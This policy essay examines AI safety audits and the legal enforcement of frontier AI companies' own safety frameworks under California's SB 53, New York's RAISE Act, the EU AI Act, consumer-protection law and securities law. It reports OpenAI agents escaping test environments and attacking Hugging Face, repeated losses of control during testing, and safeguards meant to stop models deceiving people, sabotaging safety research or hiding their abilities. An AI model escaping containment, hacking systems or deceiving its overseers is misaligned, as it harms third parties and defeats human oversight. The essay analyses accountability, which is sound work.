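Brundage and colleagues argue that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, audits can turn into rubber stamps. This can happen even when an auditor is honest, if it knows that a reputation for harsh findings will lose it work. In finance, a common test of an auditor's independence is whether one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. So few companies develop frontier AI that a specialist auditor might struggle to stay below that limit.

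Several other parties could pay for audits. Insurers could commission them before covering a company, and would want an accurate picture because they'd have to pay for accidents. Regulators could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. Business customers in sensitive fields such as medicine could share the cost. Each payer has its own bias. An insurer, for example, cares about the losses it covers and may have little interest in harms that nobody can sue over. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these arrangements because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, but the accord's published deadlines don't address payment.

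The main argument for letting companies pay is that audits can start now. Philanthropists fund some of the work, but they may not want to pay for routine checks of some of the world's richest companies. Auditors would still depend on the companies without a fee, since even an unpaid evaluator like METR needs a company's permission for access. Safeguards such as public disclosure of fees, a ban on consulting for the same client and inspections of the auditors can limit the harm from this dependence, but they haven't eliminated it in finance.

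Many participants in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Desai's firm, Schellman, offers accredited AI audits, so it could gain business from the minimum qualifications and accreditation she recommends. Chiodo has audited around 30 AI companies, and he thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would make audits much larger. Edwards directs a consultancy. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and AIUC helped write the January proposal, and all four organizations assess or certify products or would gain from wider auditing.

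These interests are a reason to examine their proposals closely, but they don't make the criticisms wrong. Anyone can check whether the two-page accord defines independence. A seller's omissions are also informative. Desai recommends disclosure of conflicts, clear methods and independent checks on quality, but not a change in who pays.

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. A company that pays into a fund but still selects the auditor can reward a lenient one with repeat business. If an independent body assigned the auditor and the company only paid the bill, the auditor would have much less to lose by writing a harsh report. This would be hard to arrange while so few firms can do the work, but the companies could begin by letting the board committee required by the accord choose the auditor without management's involvement.

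### Reading an audit statement

Suppose that Larkfield hires an equally imaginary firm, Tern Assurance, and publishes this statement under the headline "Independent audit confirms Larkfield is safe":

> Larkfield engaged Tern Assurance to assess its safeguards against chemical weapons under the Larkfield Safety Standard. Between 2 and 20 November we reviewed documents provided by management, interviewed four employees and tested the chatbot through its developer interface. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the safeguards did not operate as described, in all material respects. Management has accepted our two recommendations.

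The headline is much broader than the statement. Tern looked at one kind of danger, so its opinion doesn't cover the chatbot's advice to stop taking heart medicine or its answers to teenagers. Tern also judged Larkfield against the company's own standard without saying which version it used. If Larkfield had weakened the standard in October, Tern would have used the weaker text.

Nineteen days of work, based mostly on material from management, is an AAL-1 audit at best. Tern tested the developer interface, but most customers use the app, which may have different filters. Tern doesn't say how many requests it tried or in which languages. If it sent 59 and the filter blocked them all, the filter could still miss nearly one in 20 similar requests. If they were all in English, the tests would have missed the filter's gap in Welsh. The opinion also doesn't cover any change to the filter after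 20 November.

"Nothing came to our attention" is the wording of limited assurance. It means that Tern noticed no problem during the small amount of work it did. "As described" means only that the filter matches Larkfield's documents. If those documents describe a filter for English requests, a filter that doesn't check requests in Welsh still operates as described. "Material" lets Tern leave out failures it considers minor, and the statement gives no threshold for what counts as minor.

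The four interviews would be more valuable if Tern had chosen which employees to interview. The head of safety could have told Tern that she had twenty minutes to read the file before she signed the release form, but readers can't tell from the statement whether Tern spoke to her. They also can't tell what Tern was paid, whether it does other work for Larkfield, or whether Larkfield edited the statement.

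The last sentence may leave out the most important finding. One of the two recommendations could be to test the filter in other languages, and "accepted" doesn't mean that anyone has done it. A reader should ask Larkfield what the two recommendations are, when it will carry them out, and whether Tern will return to check.

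## When the law lets someone enforce a company's own standard

A company can usually ignore or withdraw a voluntary standard without legal consequences, unless a law requires it to follow what it has published or someone can show that it misled people about what it was doing. Governments and courts can also demand internal records, whereas testers and invited reviewers can only ask for them.

### California's SB 53

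California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines these as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

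The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, internal use and assessment by third parties. The law mostly lets the company choose its approach. For example, the company must explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any.

| Document | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Everyone, with redactions |
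| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | Everyone, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
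| Anonymised totals of incidents and staff reports | Yearly from January 2027 | The legislature and the governor |

The transparency report must summarise the company's risk assessments and their results, and state how far third parties took part. A company may remove trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Outsiders can't use the state's public records law to obtain incident reports, summaries of internal risks or reports from employees.

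The White House commitments set no deadline for reports on new models, but under SB 53 a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro could be a violation. The law exempts models that a company shares primarily for evaluation, but that exemption would be hard to apply to a model that anyone could use for free.

A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, missing a required report or making a materially misleading statement about compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a customer or campaign group that finds a breach has to persuade the Attorney General to act. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

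The law doesn't require anyone to check compliance routinely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

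Whistleblowers therefore matter a great deal. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against staff who tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a missing approval would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

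### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as its first with High ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53.

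The dispute between The Midas Project and OpenAI concerned a clause that requires extra safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that the rating alone triggered the requirement, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

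OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that experts including its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card.

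The public evidence favours the Midas Project on the wording. OpenAI pointed to its explanation in the system card, but it published the card with the model, so nobody outside the company could have relied on that explanation beforehand. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who have both criticised the company's safety practices, also read the original clause as unambiguous. SB 53 would have let OpenAI amend its framework before the release if it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

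Even on OpenAI's reading, it is uncertain whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because the company had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had treated the model's cyber ability as High as a precaution, but it did not do the same for autonomy.

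Whether OpenAI misled anyone is a separate question. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that the system card's introduction described OpenAI as "activating associated safeguards". But on page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. That admission would help OpenAI in court, because SB 53 exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

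No public ruling has settled the dispute. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. A violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so the total could have been higher if one release counted as several. Gallagher gives OpenAI's valuation at the time as $730 billion, about 730,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

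A similar dispute might now be judged against a different document. In May 2026, OpenAI designated its new Frontier Governance Framework, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards tailored to the model and its release, and describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. This wording would make it harder for a watchdog to show that OpenAI had left out a required safeguard.

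### New York and the laws on audits

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, outsiders can read the published framework and complain to the state, but can't enforce the law themselves.

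Illinois has gone further on verification. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state's SB 315 requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year. It also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised legislators on the bill. Someone checking a company in Illinois should eventually be able to ask for this mandatory audit.

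Two other states have begun to decide who may do such work. Virginia's HB 797 asks a state commission to recommend how to license independent auditors. In California, SB 813 sets up working groups on standards for verification organisations. AB 1405, also in California, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. This could keep out unqualified firms, but a university team or a non-profit might also have to register before it could call its work an audit.

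### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models regardless of the providers' own standards. All of them must keep technical documentation, for example. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

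Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to adopt and implement a "state-of-the-art" framework. They must justify their criteria for acceptable risk, describe the safeguards for each level of risk, and log how and why they change the framework. They must also confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market.

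A signatory that ignores its own framework breaks the Code but does not automatically break the Act. It would have to show the Commission that it had met its legal duties some other way. Meta also has to do this because it declined to sign the Code in 2025.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test a model for systemic risks before release, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than one already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, signatories may not retaliate against them for their tests or findings. Researchers have wanted this kind of protection for years, but the company selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes, so a parent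 with a ChatGPT account wouldn't qualify.

A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it places the model on the market. The office also receives the unredacted framework. Companies publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one such summary, although in California it counts as the framework. Readers who find it vague can't tell whether the unredacted version is more precise.

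Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine under SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

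On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Code's signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That would help the Commission show what the companies had agreed to, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to something the Act excludes. The companies' strongest defence may therefore be that their models misbehaved before going on the market, rather than that the models were well contained.

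The Commission also needs people who can understand what it receives. When the Code was finished in 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to keep up with developments in frontier AI.

### When a safety claim is untrue

Consumer-protection law applies more broadly than SB 53 because it doesn't require a catastrophe or a published framework. If a company falsely tells customers that it tests every model in a sealed environment, the statement may be deceptive wherever the company made it. The White House accord creates no legal duties, but a signatory that falsely advertised its compliance could still face a claim.

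Breaking a promise isn't always deceptive, because the company may have intended to keep it and later changed its mind. A deception case is stronger when the company described a safety measure as already in place, or kept advertising a promise after abandoning it. Courts tend to dismiss general boasts such as "we take safety seriously", since nobody can prove them false.

California is testing legal enforcement of a company's own safety standard against OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law, SB 53, didn't cover the attack and that its author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this gap a mistake. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.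 A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging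 Face told it.

That is awkward for a company that advertised robust monitoring, but it doesn't prove the claim was false. OpenAI could argue that it did monitor its models and that the monitoring failed. Internal records could show whether that is true. If staff reported earlier escapes and OpenAI kept making the same assurances, the state's case would be much stronger.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which no outside test could have revealed. But even a state can struggle to get records. The California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served a subpoena on 29 September. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's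 complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

Deception law can also cover the everyday harms that frontier laws leave out. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that children have become addicted to a product that imitates compassion. The state is relying on its deceptive-practices law as well as claims such as negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Because ChatGPT has millions of users, a penalty counted per violation could far exceed SB 53's limit, though the court would first have to decide what counts as one violation.

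The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports that the agency's investigation of OpenAI and other developers is likely to escalate.

### Promises to investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors became another audience for its safety statements. Its filings discuss the Responsible Scaling Policy and whether the company has met the threshold for automated research. Under US securities law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration document for a share sale without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they have to show intent or recklessness.

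Much of what Anthropic publishes about risk is opinion, such as its judgement that a risk is low. The US Supreme Court decided in 2015 that an honest opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an honest opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it that investors would expect to know. If Anthropic told investors that a risk was low without mentioning that its own specialists disagreed, the statement could be misleading even if the executives believed it.

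A warning can also mislead if it describes something as a possibility after it has happened. Before selling its shares, Anthropic replaced its warning about the research threshold with a statement that it had met the threshold, so buyers had the later version. To challenge the earlier warning, they would need evidence that Anthropic already knew it had met the threshold when it gave the warning, and that they lost money because of the warning.

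Securities law is a poor tool for checking safety because investors must show a financial loss. A weak filter for biological weapons may never affect the share price, and if the price rises, investors have little to claim. They also usually can't demand internal documents until a judge allows the case to proceed. Shareholders of companies incorporated in Delaware, such as Anthropic, can sometimes inspect board minutes before suing, but they need a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing.

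The threat of a lawsuit may also change what companies publish. Executives have a reason to check a safety claim before making it, and their lawyers have a reason to delete any claim the company isn't required to make. Disclosing embarrassing gaps in a Risk Report protects the company against an accusation of concealment, but it also gives opposing lawyers a list of problems to start from.

### Who would verify compliance under the federal bills

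None of the main proposals for a federal law on frontier AI had passed by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a survey by the newsletter Transformer, each of the three leading proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see how staff apply a standard day to day. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also provide for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so there would be fewer requirements to check companies against.

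All three would move at least part of the checking from the companies to the government, and none would override stronger state laws. The White House, by contrast, recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, according to Gallagher, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal law based on that recommendation could remove California's power to enforce a framework without replacing it.

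### Whether enforcement rewards weak wording

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary chatbot company, grows large enough for SB 53 to apply. Its standard promises that two outside chemists will test each release for ten days. If they stop after nine days, Larkfield has broken the law. A competitor that promises only "appropriate expert testing" could hire one chemist for an afternoon and have a good defence. Larkfield's lawyers would therefore have a reason to suggest vaguer wording like the competitor's.

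Gallagher argues that this has already happened. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to cover its legal duties. Gallagher says this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Two months later, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause from the voluntary policy and did not have to change its legal framework. OpenAI did something similar when it moved to a separate legal document three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

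Other explanations are possible. The laws use their own definitions of risk and computing thresholds, so a separate document may be easier to maintain. A company that wants to experiment with demanding rules may also be more willing to publish them if a mistake can't lead to a fine. And companies were weakening their promises before any of these laws applied.

Enforcement can also put pressure on what a company finds when it assesses its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. That pressure existed when the only penalty was embarrassment, and the prospect of a fine would add to it. A company can avoid a strict rule by finding that its model falls just below the threshold, and outsiders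 would find this harder to spot than a change to the rule's wording.

SB 53 also gives companies some control over when its duties apply, because each developer's framework has to explain how it decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. If a company sets a high bar for what counts as a substantial modification, a large jump in ability may not require a new report. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had carried out further evaluations.

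A precise promise is still easier for outsiders to check, as a case from before SB 53 shows. In August 2025 xAI said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could compare the score with the limit. Under SB 53, a clause like that would be among the easiest for the Attorney General to enforce, so a company that leaves one in its standard gives outsiders power over the company.

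Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends the law's lack of detailed requirements, saying the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to choose the best standards. This is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a weaker one for letting each company decide how much of its own policy the law can enforce. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a government regulator oversees that body.

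So far, the evidence best supports a limited version of the worry, which is that companies have kept their most detailed promises outside the documents that the law enforces. The EU's Code makes this harder by requiring a framework that is at least state of the art, so a company can't comply just by keeping a vague promise. For now, the AI Office is largely responsible for deciding what counts as state of the art, using documents that the public can't read in full.
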